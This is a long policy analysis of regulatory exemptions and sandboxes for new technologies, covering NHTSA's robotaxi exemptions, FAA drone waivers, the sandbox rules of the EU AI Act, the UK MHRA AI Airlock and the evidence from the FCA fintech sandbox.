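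Changing a safety rule is slow. American headlight rules were written for cars with one high beam and one low beam, so they excluded adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers. Toyota asked NHTSA to change the standard in 2013. The agency proposed a new version in October 2018 and issued the final rule in February 2022, almost nine years after Toyota's request and three months after Congress ordered it to. Drivers in Europe could already buy this safety feature.

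That case is probably slower than most. NHTSA took two years, from March 2020 to March 2022, to go from a proposal to a final rule adapting its crash-protection standards to cars without a steering wheel. But even two years is a long time for software, and a firm may have developed several newer versions before it can legally sell the first.

Goodwin, a critic of waivers, calls rulemaking "incredibly slow" and notes that the delay also frustrates administrations that want to repeal rules. A waiver lets them effectively repeal a rule almost immediately for the firms they choose. Supporters like this speed, but it is part of what worries Goodwin, because the slow steps of rulemaking are when other people can object.

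The critics' case is weakest on what should happen while a rule is being amended. The coalition asks Congress to strengthen the expert agencies, which might speed up the process, but it proposes nothing for a firm whose product already serves the purpose of a rule that will take years to amend. Goodwin leaves more room for exemptions, because he doesn't object to the waiver powers that Congress has long given to bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Railroad Administration, where the agency's head decides and the public can usually comment. NHTSA used a similar power to exempt Zoox.

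## The case for exempting one product at a time on proof of equal safety

Transport regulators were granting exemptions long before anyone built a driverless car. A firm usually has to prove that the one product it names is as safe as one that meets the rules. Some laws instead let the firm show that an exemption would serve the public without lowering safety. The agency that wrote the rules judges the proof, usually after inviting public comment, and denies the exemption if the proof is inadequate.

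People who agree on little else support this approach. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, backed Zoox's application as a controlled way to gather the data that future standards will need. So did MEMA (2026), the trade association for vehicle suppliers, which doesn't usually comment on individual exemptions. Even Goodwin accepts powers of this kind. The firm must prove that its product is equally safe, and engineers who know the rule decide. But the approach works only if someone can compare the product with a compliant one, and regulators can do that for only part of what an AI system does.

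### How the Federal Aviation Administration bends its rules

Anyone can petition the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for an exemption under Part 11 of its regulations. The petitioner has to name the rule, say how much relief it wants and explain why the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, so saving itself money isn't enough. It also has to explain why the exemption would not harm safety, or how it would provide a level of safety at least equal to the rule's. The FAA normally publishes a summary and invites comments. It can skip that step if the request matches one it has already granted, so the first exemption can shorten the process for firms that later request the same one.

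An exemption cannot address a new danger that no rule covers, because there is nothing to waive. For aircraft, the FAA then writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for one type of aircraft with a novel feature. These must establish a level of safety equal to that of the ordinary regulations, but they can fall short. The lithium batteries in Boeing's 787 had special conditions and still failed badly enough to ground the fleet in 2013. Car regulation has no such step. NHTSA can waive the requirement for a pedal in a car that drives itself, but it has no ready means of adding a test for the system that replaces the driver, except as a condition of the waiver.

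Drones needed an even looser test. An aircraft normally needs an airworthiness certificate, and the process for getting one was designed around machines that carry people. Section 44807 of the federal transport code lets the Transportation Department decide that a drone can fly safely without a certificate, based on its size, weight and speed and how close it will fly to airports and crowds. Officials had no compliant delivery drone to compare with, so they instead judged how much damage the machine could do and where.

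Drones under 55 pounds fly under a separate set of rules called Part 107. The FAA can waive some of these, including the rule that the pilot must keep the drone in sight, if it finds that the flight would be safe under the waiver's terms. It can't waive the sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for pay, so delivery firms have had to get both an exemption and the certification that airlines need.

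### From drone waivers to a general rule

*Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the sight rule became such an obstacle because a pilot or a chain of observers has to watch the drone for the whole flight. That works for a roof inspection but not for a flood that covers dozens of miles, so operators asked for permission one operation at a time. The FAA approved 1,229 operations beyond the pilot's sight in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023, according to a Transportation Department Inspector General report summarised by DRONELIFE (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* gives a forecast of over a million for 2027.

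No office can study a million applications, and even at lower volumes the process was hard for outsiders to follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the FAA had published no guidance clearly explaining how it reviewed these requests or which of its offices took part. AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Proposes Rule for Long-Range Drone Operations* reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the case-by-case approvals cumbersome when he announced their proposed replacement.

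The permissions did produce data. The FAA requires monthly flight reports as a condition of approval for complex flights beyond the pilot's sight. Its BEYOND programme had logged 70,563 flights by the end of its first phase in 2024, including 48,383 beyond the pilot's sight. But the Inspector General found that the programme included too few kinds of participant and mission, which limited what it could achieve.

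FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published in August 2025, proposes a new Part 108 that would replace individual waivers with performance-based requirements. The rule would apply to low-altitude drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, including those for package delivery, farming and surveying. The proposal drew more than a million comments.

The hardest dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Under Part 107, a drone yields to every other aircraft. The proposal would, in some places, require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, the controlled airspace around busier airports and the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the comment period in January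 2026 to hear more about this provision. DroneXL (2026) blames the dispute for the agency missing President Trump's deadline of 1 February 2026.

A 2024 statute sets a second deadline of 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final rule since 10 July, but as of 3 December the rule had not been published, so firms still need permission for each operation. GAO has recommended that the FAA set out who will do what, and by when, to make sure drones can communicate with other aircraft and avoid them. The Transportation Department agreed.

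Supporters of case-by-case relief can fairly cite drones as an example of it leading to a general rule. The regulator started with no applicable standard, permitted a few flights, then thousands, and used the experience to write the rule. But this took a long time, and because the permitted drones had to keep out of everyone's way, tens of thousands of flights could show very little about what happens when the pilot of a small plane has to avoid a drone. A regulator learns from an exemption how the exempted conduct works under the exemption's terms, and a general rule nearly always changes those terms.

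### Four grounds for exempting a car

Car makers in the United States don't get federal approval before they sell a model. They certify for themselves that it meets the safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. A maker that can't truthfully certify needs an exemption under Part 555 of the agency's regulations, on one of four grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a small manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
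- The exemption would make it easier to develop or test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- It would make it easier to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of compliant vehicles.

A hardship exemption can last three years. The others last two, with no more than 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months.

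The equivalence test applies fully to the whole vehicle only on the last ground, which Zoox used. The hardship ground requires no proof of equal safety, and a low-emission vehicle can be somewhat less safe as long as the loss isn't unreasonable. Most driverless cars are electric, so the low-emission ground is open to them too.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, initially certified its robotaxi as compliant rather than seeking an exemption, reasoning that requirements written for a driver don't apply to a car without one. NHTSA disagreed and investigated. In a June 2025 letter, Zoox still called its reading of the standards "reasonable and logical", but it acknowledged the agency's position that hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors were mandatory.

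Zoox first obtained permission for demonstrations only. NHTSA had long run an exemption programme for research and demonstrations with imported vehicles, which by its count covered 347 automated vehicles in 295 projects across 31 states from 2016 to 2024. The agency opened the programme to American-built vehicles in 2025, and Zoox began giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption to charge fares.

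General Motors had earlier sought relief from parts of 16 standards for an electric car with no steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC*. It withdrew that first petition in 2020 and a second one in 2024, according to ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis*. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025. NHTSA sent it questions, then opened a 30-day comment period in March 2026 that drew 120 comments, as the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* records. The grant took effect on 31 July 2026, a little over eleven months after the application.

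The exemption partly waives eight standards, and in each it is fairly easy to see which parts depend on there being a driver and what an engineer could compare instead.

| Standard | What presupposes a driver | What a comparison can rest on |
|---|---|---|
| 103 (defrosting) and 104 (wipers) | Somebody looks out through the windscreen | Nobody does, but the sensors still have to work in frost and rain |
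| 108 (lamps) | The driver switches between high and low beam and has an indicator to watch | The light that other road users see, which a laboratory can measure |
| 111 (rear visibility) | Mirrors and a camera image show the driver what is behind | Whether the sensors cover the same area |
| 135 (brakes) | A pedal, and warning lights in the driver's view | Stopping distance |
| 201 (interior impact) | Sun visors | What a passenger's head can hit in a crash |
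| 205 (glass) | Glass clear enough to drive by | The strength of the glass, whatever its tint |
| 208 (crash protection) | Airbag warning labels, normally on the sun visor | Crash tests, and whether passengers see the warning somewhere else |

Most of these are nearly trivial. A car with no sun visor needs another place for the airbag label, and Zoox included a label in its application. On brakes, Zoox told the agency that independent braking and active suspension shortened its car's stopping distances, a claim that anyone with a test track can check.

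Wipers let a driver see in the rain. A driverless car's sensors still have to see in the rain, and no standard measures how well they do. NHTSA dealt with this by barring the exempted cars from running in adverse weather, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. That is a sensible solution, but it doesn't show that the car without wipers is as safe in the wet as the car with them.

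NHTSA accepted Zoox's case on the hardware but treated the driving software as something to watch. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software "will operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026).

NHTSA oversees Zoox's cars through conditions on the exemption. Trained remote assistants, all based in the United States, must be available at all times, and children under eight can't ride alone. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and report each month on lane departures, traffic citations and times when the driving system disengaged. After a crash, it must give the agency data, video and police reports by set deadlines. It must also publish maps of where the cars run, and it can't sell the cars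 to the public. NHTSA permits operation through Operational Authorizations, which it can widen as the technology matures.

Baker Donelson reports that NHTSA may modify, suspend or revoke an authorization at its discretion, and can order every vehicle to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk. NHTSA could therefore take Zoox's cars off the road immediately if they proved dangerous, even if the company had obeyed every condition. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, the director could revoke a waiver only for a breach of the agreement.

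Opponents think the agency should never have got that far. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, quoted NHTSA's own guidance that exemptions are "not a device to excuse non-compliance" because a rule is inconvenient or doesn't suit the maker's preferred design. The point has some force, since a robotaxi can have a steering wheel, as Waymo's do. Zoox chose a carriage with two rows of seats facing each other, which conflicted with the standards. But the overall-safety ground exists for makers who prefer a different design and can show that it is no less safe, so the guidance is a better argument against a weak application than against this kind of application.

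A stronger objection comes from an incident described in Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and not marked with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out under a remote assistant's guidance. Zoox notified NHTSA five days later, as its demonstration exemption required, and recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars to update the software. In the same month as the recall, NHTSA approved up to 5,000 more cars.

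Neither the eight standards nor any others that an ordinary car must meet cover recognising smoke, so a perfect score on every comparison in the table would not have revealed the fault. The reporting duty, which is part of the exemption's supervision, did reveal it fairly quickly, and that supports the way NHTSA designed the exemption. The proof of equal safety played no role in catching this danger.

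### Nuro, the Cybercab and driverless trucks

The equivalence approach had an easier start in February 2020, when NHTSA granted its first Part 555 exemption for an automated vehicle to the R2, a small delivery vehicle made by the Californian company Nuro. The R2 carried groceries and no people, and its top speed was 25 miles an hour, so it had to meet only the short standard for low-speed vehicles. Nuro applied on the low-emission ground for relief from three of that standard's requirements: mirrors, a windscreen and a rule about when the reversing camera's display must switch off. With nobody on board, the windscreen had no one to protect and the display had no driver to distract. The exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, but Nuro never built them in large numbers and later turned to licensing its driving software to other companies.

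Tesla avoided the exemption process for its Cybercab, which also has no human controls. When Zoox got its exemption in July 2026, Tesla had already begun production without saying how it would get the car approved. It then self-certified the car as compliant, as Zoox had once done. An investigation into the Cybercab opened in September 2026.

Zoox waited eleven months, answered NHTSA's questions in a public docket, accepted a limit on the number of vehicles, and now reports every month. A maker that certifies its own car does none of this and can build as many as it likes unless NHTSA proves it wrong. If that route works for a car with no pedals, few companies will choose to apply for an exemption, and the agency will lose the conditions that come with one. Exempting one product at a time therefore depends on NHTSA's willingness to pursue firms that skip the process.

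Trucks come under a different agency and a different law. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration can grant an exemption for up to five years if it would probably provide at least as much safety as the rule does. One rule requires a driver whose truck stops on the highway to set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. The driverless-truck company Aurora proposed flashing lights on the cab instead. In December 2024 the agency turned down a request from Aurora and Waymo because they hadn't shown that the lights would warn other drivers as well as triangles do. The agency has since become more lenient, giving Aurora a three-month waiver in October 2025 and self-driving trucks an exemption for the full five years in October 2026.

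Warning lights suit an equivalence test because researchers can put a truck on a closed road and record how far away drivers notice it and slow down. But the test does not measure the truck's ability to drive itself. The trucking law also sets no limit on the number of vehicles, so over five years an exemption could grow to cover a large share of an industry.

Congress has considered applying the equivalence test to how a vehicle drives, which is what people worry about. A draft House bill of May 2026, the BUILD 250 Act, would require the maker of a self-driving truck to write a safety case, meaning a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. According to Baker Donelson, the safety case would cover the conditions in which the truck is designed to operate, how it was tested, and how it detects pedestrians and cyclists.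 Efforts in Congress to write equivalent safety into vehicle law seem to have stalled for now.

### Proving that a judgement is as safe

To show that one product is at least as safe as another, a regulator needs something to measure, a figure for the compliant product, and a decision about how large a difference it will tolerate. All three are available for brakes, because the regulator can measure stopping distance and the standard sets the limit.

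Equal safety is hard to define for driving in traffic. Crashes per mile seem like a natural measure, but the result depends on which human drivers the software is compared with. Software that crashes less than the average driver, a figure that includes drunk and exhausted people, may crash more than sober drivers or taxi drivers on the same streets. People care most about deaths, but these are so rare that it would take years to detect a difference with a fleet of 2,500 cars. Someone also has to decide whether fewer collisions overall would make up for a new kind of accident that human drivers almost never have, such as driving into a fire scene.

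Part 555 avoids these questions because the standards regulate vehicles, while the states license drivers. A car's compliance doesn't depend on who drives it, so when the agency finds that Zoox's vehicle matches a compliant car, it hasn't compared how the two are driven. In NHTSA's survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, the last failure before the crash lay with the driver in about 94% of cases. A test that leaves out driving therefore leaves out most of what goes wrong on roads, although drivers didn't necessarily cause 94% of crashes, since a bad junction or worn tyres may have contributed to the driver's mistake.

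This can produce odd results. Waymo modifies conventional cars, which keep their steering wheels and pedals, so its software can carry paying passengers without a federal exemption. Zoox's software does the same job, but because its vehicle lacks a pedal, Zoox must file monthly reports and operate within weather limits, and the federal government can stop its fleet. Supporters of the exemption process can reasonably say that the missing pedal let NHTSA get oversight it should have had anyway.

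That oversight may not last. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists the standards the agency is rewriting, including most of those it waived for Zoox. Vimal (2026) reports that Zoox itself wants the standards changed. When makers no longer need exemptions, NHTSA will have nothing to attach conditions to, though it could still order recalls and require crash reports. Morrison expects the first federal standards for driving software by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029, but the three-year project meant to inform them began only in July 2026. If the old requirements go before the new ones arrive, cars like Zoox's could spend some years with less federal supervision than they have today. NHTSA could avoid this by timing the two changes together, but an obsolete pedal rule would then stay in force longer.

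Vehicle rules at least specify equipment such as a brake pedal, but no written standard sets how often a licensed clinician may wrongly renew a prescription before the work counts as unsafe. Doctronic's evidence is its software's agreement with clinicians, which is a poor measure of safety because software that repeated every mistake a doctor made would score 100%.

A better test is possible for a narrow task like prescription renewals. Drug regulators already accept trials showing that a new treatment is no worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. Similarly, a panel of physicians could review decisions made by the software and by clinicians on the same patients, without knowing which was which, and count the harmful ones, such as a missed drug interaction or a refill for someone who needed to be examined. Much of this could be done while clinicians still made every real decision,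 so that part would require no waiver. But it would miss whatever changes when no clinician is involved, including what patients leave out when they type answers to a machine. The test would also be hard to extend to a first diagnosis, where good doctors disagree about the right answer.

Advocates of broader waivers will say that requiring proof nobody knows how to produce keeps out good products along with bad ones. That is a fair criticism of requiring proof of equal safety before a product is allowed on the market, when the product must exercise judgement in traffic or in medicine. With Zoox, NHTSA demanded proof for the parts of the car it could measure, let the rest onto the road in limited conditions, and collected reports. The agency will have to learn from those reports whether the software drives as well as a person, while passengers are already paying for rides.

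## The case for supervised testing with the rules left in force

A regulator can also supervise a firm's tests without waiving any rule. The European Union takes this approach in the sandboxes under its AI Act, the 2024 law that sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. A firm that joins a sandbox gets advice, a supervised trial and some protection from fines, but its product must still meet every requirement before it goes on sale.

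Supervised testing with the rules left in force makes sense if a firm's main problem is that it doesn't know what the law requires. Zoox knew exactly which rules its robotaxi broke, but a company that sells software for filtering job applicants may not know whether its product complies. The EU AI Act classes this software as high-risk and requires it to be accurate and robust and to allow human oversight, but it gives no figure for accuracy and doesn't specify how closely a recruiter must check the results. Ahern (2025) explains in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that the law is hard to apply because it works through principles, spans many sectors, and protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

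Financial sandboxes helped firms deal with rules that were not written for their products. The EU wrote the AI Act for AI, so the best argument for waivers, that the rules are obsolete, hardly applies to it. The recruitment company needs a regulator who will tell it how much testing is enough. If the rules stay in force, the people exposed to the trial keep the protection of the law, which addresses much of what Public Citizen and its allies object to in waivers.

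### What a firm gets from an AI Act sandbox

Article 57, as adopted in 2024, requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, run by the authorities it has named to apply the Act. Governments may share a sandbox or join an existing one that covers their country equally well. They may also add regional or local sandboxes. If a project uses personal data, the national data protection authority must be involved.

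Joining a sandbox is voluntary. Article 58 requires authorities to admit applicants on open and fair criteria and to answer them within three months. Small firms and start-ups get priority and normally pay nothing. The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan covering what the firm will test, how, under what conditions and for how long. The Act doesn't cap the number of people involved. During the trial the authority helps the firm look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it can suspend or end the trial if the firm can't reduce them.

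When testing ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, what happened and what both sides learned. The firm can use the report in its conformity assessment, the procedure in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act. Assessors and market inspectors must take the report "positively into account", which should save time but does not guarantee any outcome. The public sees an exit report only if the firm and the authority agree to publish it. Authorities must also report every year on results, incidents and possible changes to the Act, and put at least a summary online.

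The protection from fines could be worth a lot, since a breach of the high-risk requirements can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act itself bars fines for breaching it if a firm keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It bars fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law also took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on how to comply. The supervising authority can still order the firm to fix a fault or stop.

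The firm also remains liable to anyone its trial injures. If the regulator's advice is wrong, the firm escapes a fine, but the victim can still claim damages from the firm. That seems a fair way to divide the cost of a mistake, though a small firm might feel wronged if it has to pay damages after following official advice.

### Old data and live tests

Article 59 does loosen another law, the EU's data protection rules, which restrict how a firm can use personal data collected for a different purpose. Inside a sandbox, a firm may reuse such data to develop, train and test an AI system that serves a substantial public interest, in fields such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services. A hospital's scans, for example, could help train software that detects tumours, and Article 59 doesn't require anyone to ask the patients again.

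The conditions are strict. The firm must need the data to meet the Act's requirements and show that anonymous or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, may not pass on any personal data created in the sandbox, and must delete everything when its participation or the retention period ends. Its use of the data may not lead to decisions that affect the people it describes. The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

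Article 60 covers live tests outside a sandbox, for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The firm sends a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which monitors products on sale, and registers the test in an EU database. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. The people it affects must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. Police tests don't require consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people concerned.

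If a lender tested a faulty model under Article 60 and it turned down a borrower, the borrower would have knowingly consented to the test and the lender could reverse the refusal. The SANDBOX Act doesn't guarantee either protection. A robotaxi firm couldn't get this consent from pedestrians, but separate EU legislation covers road vehicles anyway.

Under Article 60, a testing plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The SANDBOX Act has a similar rule, which its critics dislike, but gives agencies 90 days. The European version is easier to defend because it allows a test of limited length on people who have agreed to it, while the American one could allow two years of commercial sales.

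### One working sandbox

The Act required member states to have their sandboxes running by 2 August 2026. A year before that date, only Spain had one, according to a count by the European Parliament's research service cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans.

By May 2026 Spain's sandbox was still the only one in operation, as The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported. That month the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, provisionally agreed to move the deadline to August 2027 as part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to lighten the EU's digital rules. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial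 intelligence* (2026), about five weeks before the original deadline.

The Commission was late too. It has to adopt detailed rules on how sandboxes work, but it published a draft only in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and took comments into January. The final version was still missing when Shaping Tomorrow wrote about the delays in July, so governments had to design their sandboxes without it.

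Spain's national AI supervision agency has taken 12 high-risk systems into its sandbox. That is a respectable start for one country, but a sandbox built on advice uses a lot of skilled staff for each firm it helps. Ahern makes the same point about the financial sandboxes, which served a chosen few, while simpler advice services could reach far more small firms. She also worries that national authorities will interpret the Act differently. Participation in one country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect across the EU, so a firm could choose the authority whose interpretation suits it best.

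A central sandbox might help with that. The Commission's omnibus proposal included one at EU level. In a January briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm CMS expected the Commission's AI Office to run it from 2028.

### Whether the Act allows relief, and whether firms will come without it

Legal scholars disagree about whether an AI Act sandbox can suspend any of the Act's requirements. Ahern thinks it can't, but Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may grant temporary derogations under certain conditions, provided that fundamental rights are not at risk. Under such a derogation, a firm could comply in phases, for instance by postponing some of its documentation or logging. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, uses the word "sandbox" for schemes with and without relief from rules, so the word alone doesn't settle the question.

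The text of the Act favours Ahern's reading, since no clause lets an authority waive a requirement. The best support for the other reading is a sentence in Article 57 that tells authorities to use their discretionary powers to support innovation. But they must do so within the limits of the law, so they may have discretion over how to apply a logging requirement, but not the power to drop it.

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when a firm sells a system or puts it into service. The Act does not count a live test as either if the test meets the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. A firm whose logging is still incomplete can therefore run such a test without a derogation, but it must finish the logging before it sells the system.

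The lack of relief matters far more for the other laws that apply alongside the AI Act. A European company like Doctronic could get good advice in a sandbox on testing its software and keeping a human in control, but the sandbox could not let the software renew a prescription if national law reserves this to doctors. The Act's protection from fines wouldn't help much either, since it covers only administrative fines and practising medicine without a licence is a crime in many countries.

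Ahern suspects that many firms will stay away. Besides the lack of relief, she points to worries about confidentiality, because a firm has to show its unfinished product to a public authority. Under the AI Act, the same national authorities may advise a firm and later enforce the law against it. She also notes that a firm leaves the sandbox without a presumption of conformity. A company that follows an official European standard gets this presumption, so the law treats its product as compliant unless somebody shows otherwise. An exit report carries less weight, so once the standards are ready, following them may be cheaper and safer than spending months with a regulator. CIPL (2025), a think tank on data policy with corporate members, advises firms to ask whether a sandbox is the best way to get what they want before committing staff and money.

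There is some evidence that firms want advice even when it comes without exemptions. The French data protection authority's sandbox cannot lift any data protection rule, yet it received around 60 applications in its first round in 2021, from which the authority picked 12 projects to support. The sandbox offered free help with a law that already applied to the applicants. Attracting firms to the AI Act's sandboxes is harder for now, because the omnibus also postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, and few companies will hurry to get advice about obligations that don't yet bind them.

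### The AI Airlock

Britain has tried supervised testing of medical AI without relaxing the rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, opened its AI Airlock in 2024 for AI software that counts as a medical device. The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, but the Airlock follows the same principle. Taking part doesn't count as approval, and a firm's product still has to go through the normal process for medical devices.

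The MHRA announced the first five products in December 2024 and chose them largely for the regulatory problems they raised. Lenus Health's product predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are likely to get worse. Philips entered a system that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and AutoMedica entered one that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Newton's Tree entered a service that monitors how other AI products perform after hospitals have started using them. The agency published reports on this pilot in 2025 and admitted a second group that year, including tools for writing up consultations and for diagnosing cancer and eye disease.

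The MHRA could learn much of what it wanted to know without anyone breaking a rule. A tester can check whether AutoMedica's software invents recommendations by asking it questions and comparing the answers with the guideline, without involving a patient. A radiologist can likewise check a radiology summary against the scan. Regulators everywhere face these questions, so the published reports are also useful to people outside the scheme. The AI Act, by contrast, doesn't guarantee that exit reports will be published.

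The Airlock is less useful for a product meant to act alone, such as Doctronic's, because tests on past cases miss whatever changes when no clinician is involved. And because the Airlock has included only a handful of products, which the agency picked itself, nobody can tell whether it gets safe software to patients sooner than the ordinary process would.

### The member states accept exemptions

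Outside the AI Act, the EU has moved closer to offering relief from existing rules. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for regulatory sandboxes, together with a European Innovation Act. According to Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law, the Commission had earlier described the plan as a common framework for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover. The AI Act's sandboxes would therefore keep their own rules.

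Council Recommendations are not binding, but Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes this one as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". This is plausible, because a government that watches firms operate without a national rule may decide it doesn't need the rule. But the Commission proposed the plan without an impact assessment, according to the Dutch government's note to its parliament (1848.nl, *Fiche*, 2026).

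The member states agreed on the Recommendation on 4 December 2026. In its statement that day, the Council accepted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, or a more flexible application of them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the Recommendation, governments should set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover eligibility, liability, confidentiality and how a product gets to market after the trial. They should also have procedures for stopping an experiment that fails or could cause harm. The Recommendation encourages cross-border sandboxes and gives guidance on collecting and analysing the results. The article does not list an equivalence test among the conditions, so a country could presumably grant an exemption without one.

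The Council's position is more consistent with the AI Act than it first appears. The EU has refused to suspend the new rules it wrote for AI, but it now accepts that national authorities may suspend older rules that were not written with AI in mind. It hasn't given those authorities the power to do so. In most countries, a Recommendation doesn't allow a regulator to set a statute aside. A regulator that wanted to let software renew prescriptions would first need its legislature to allow the exception, as Utah's did when it set up its AI office.

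## Whether sandboxes bring benefits: the evidence from finance

Governments setting up AI sandboxes have had little chance to see one in operation. The Regulatory Review reports that supporters of the European scheme therefore point to British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority has run a sandbox since 2016. There is fairly good evidence that this sandbox helped the firms it admitted, but hardly anyone has studied whether it helped their customers.

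### Getting into the British sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets out five tests for applicants. The product must be for the British market, be genuinely new, offer consumers something better and be ready to test. The firm must also need the FCA's help, so a large compliance staff or a product that easily fits the existing rules counts against it. A product that would help people get round their legal obligations also counts against the firm.

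The sandbox team replies within two or three weeks, and a panel of senior staff considers the applications that remain. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* warns that firms turned away at the first stage get no detailed feedback and can't appeal. The FCA originally took firms in groups called cohorts, but it has accepted applications all year round since the seventh cohort in 2021. Getting in has become harder. *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that the FCA accepted 131 of the 375 applications to the first five cohorts, or 35%. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 of 142, though some of those firms may still have been waiting for an answer.

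Each firm gets a case officer, who helps it design a test that usually lasts up to six months. The FCA can limit the number or type of customers, and it won't admit tests that involve taking deposits, underwriting insurance or running a trading venue. Every firm needs an exit plan so it can close the test at any point with little harm to the people taking part.

Other safeguards depend on the product, and the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples. One firm promised to sell customers' houses within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. When software gave financial advice, a qualified adviser usually checked it. In one test, customers got the software's report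 immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

### How little relief the firms received

The FCA now tells applicants that the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space" and that it won't write special rules for them. A firm that wants to carry out a regulated activity needs authorisation before its test starts. It usually gets a restricted authorisation, limited to the test. By 2017, this was the form of help the FCA had used most.

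The FCA can also waive its own rules, though not national or international law, but it seems to have done so rarely. The 2017 report mentions waivers only in a list of available tools. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) gives headline figures for all its support for innovative firms. These include 101 new or amended authorisations and 149 informal steers (early opinions that a firm follows at its own risk), but no waivers. Neither publication gives the total number of waivers.

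Any benefit firms got from the British sandbox came mostly through advice, supervision and an easier route to a licence. Its results are therefore better evidence for the EU's approach than for the SANDBOX Act or the AI labs in the Clarity Act, which offer firms relief from rules.

Some obstacles also had nothing to do with the FCA's rules. Several firms in the first two cohorts couldn't test as planned because banks refused to give them accounts, and no FCA waiver would have changed that.

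### What the sandbox did for firms

The main statistical study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020, revised 2023), examines whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. Three of its four authors work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

The FCA chooses promising firms, which would probably raise more money than others anyway, so comparing them with ordinary start-ups would prove little. The economists instead compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA would admit later. After dropping large companies and firms with missing data, they had 56 firms from the first five cohorts, which they followed quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. Leaving out a few control variables, they estimated this equation:

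log(1 + capital raised) = firm effect + quarter effect + β × entered + error

The firm effect accounts for a firm's constant traits, such as its industry, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that affects all firms at once, such as a boom in technology investment. "Entered" is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β therefore measures how much a firm's fundraising changed after it joined, compared with firms still waiting to join.

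Firms raised an estimated 15% more capital after entering the sandbox (β = 0.148), which the economists put at $700,000. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 2% to 27%. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter also rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

They then compared 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 financial technology firms that had never been in the sandbox, matched on age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's sex. The estimated increase was again about 15%.

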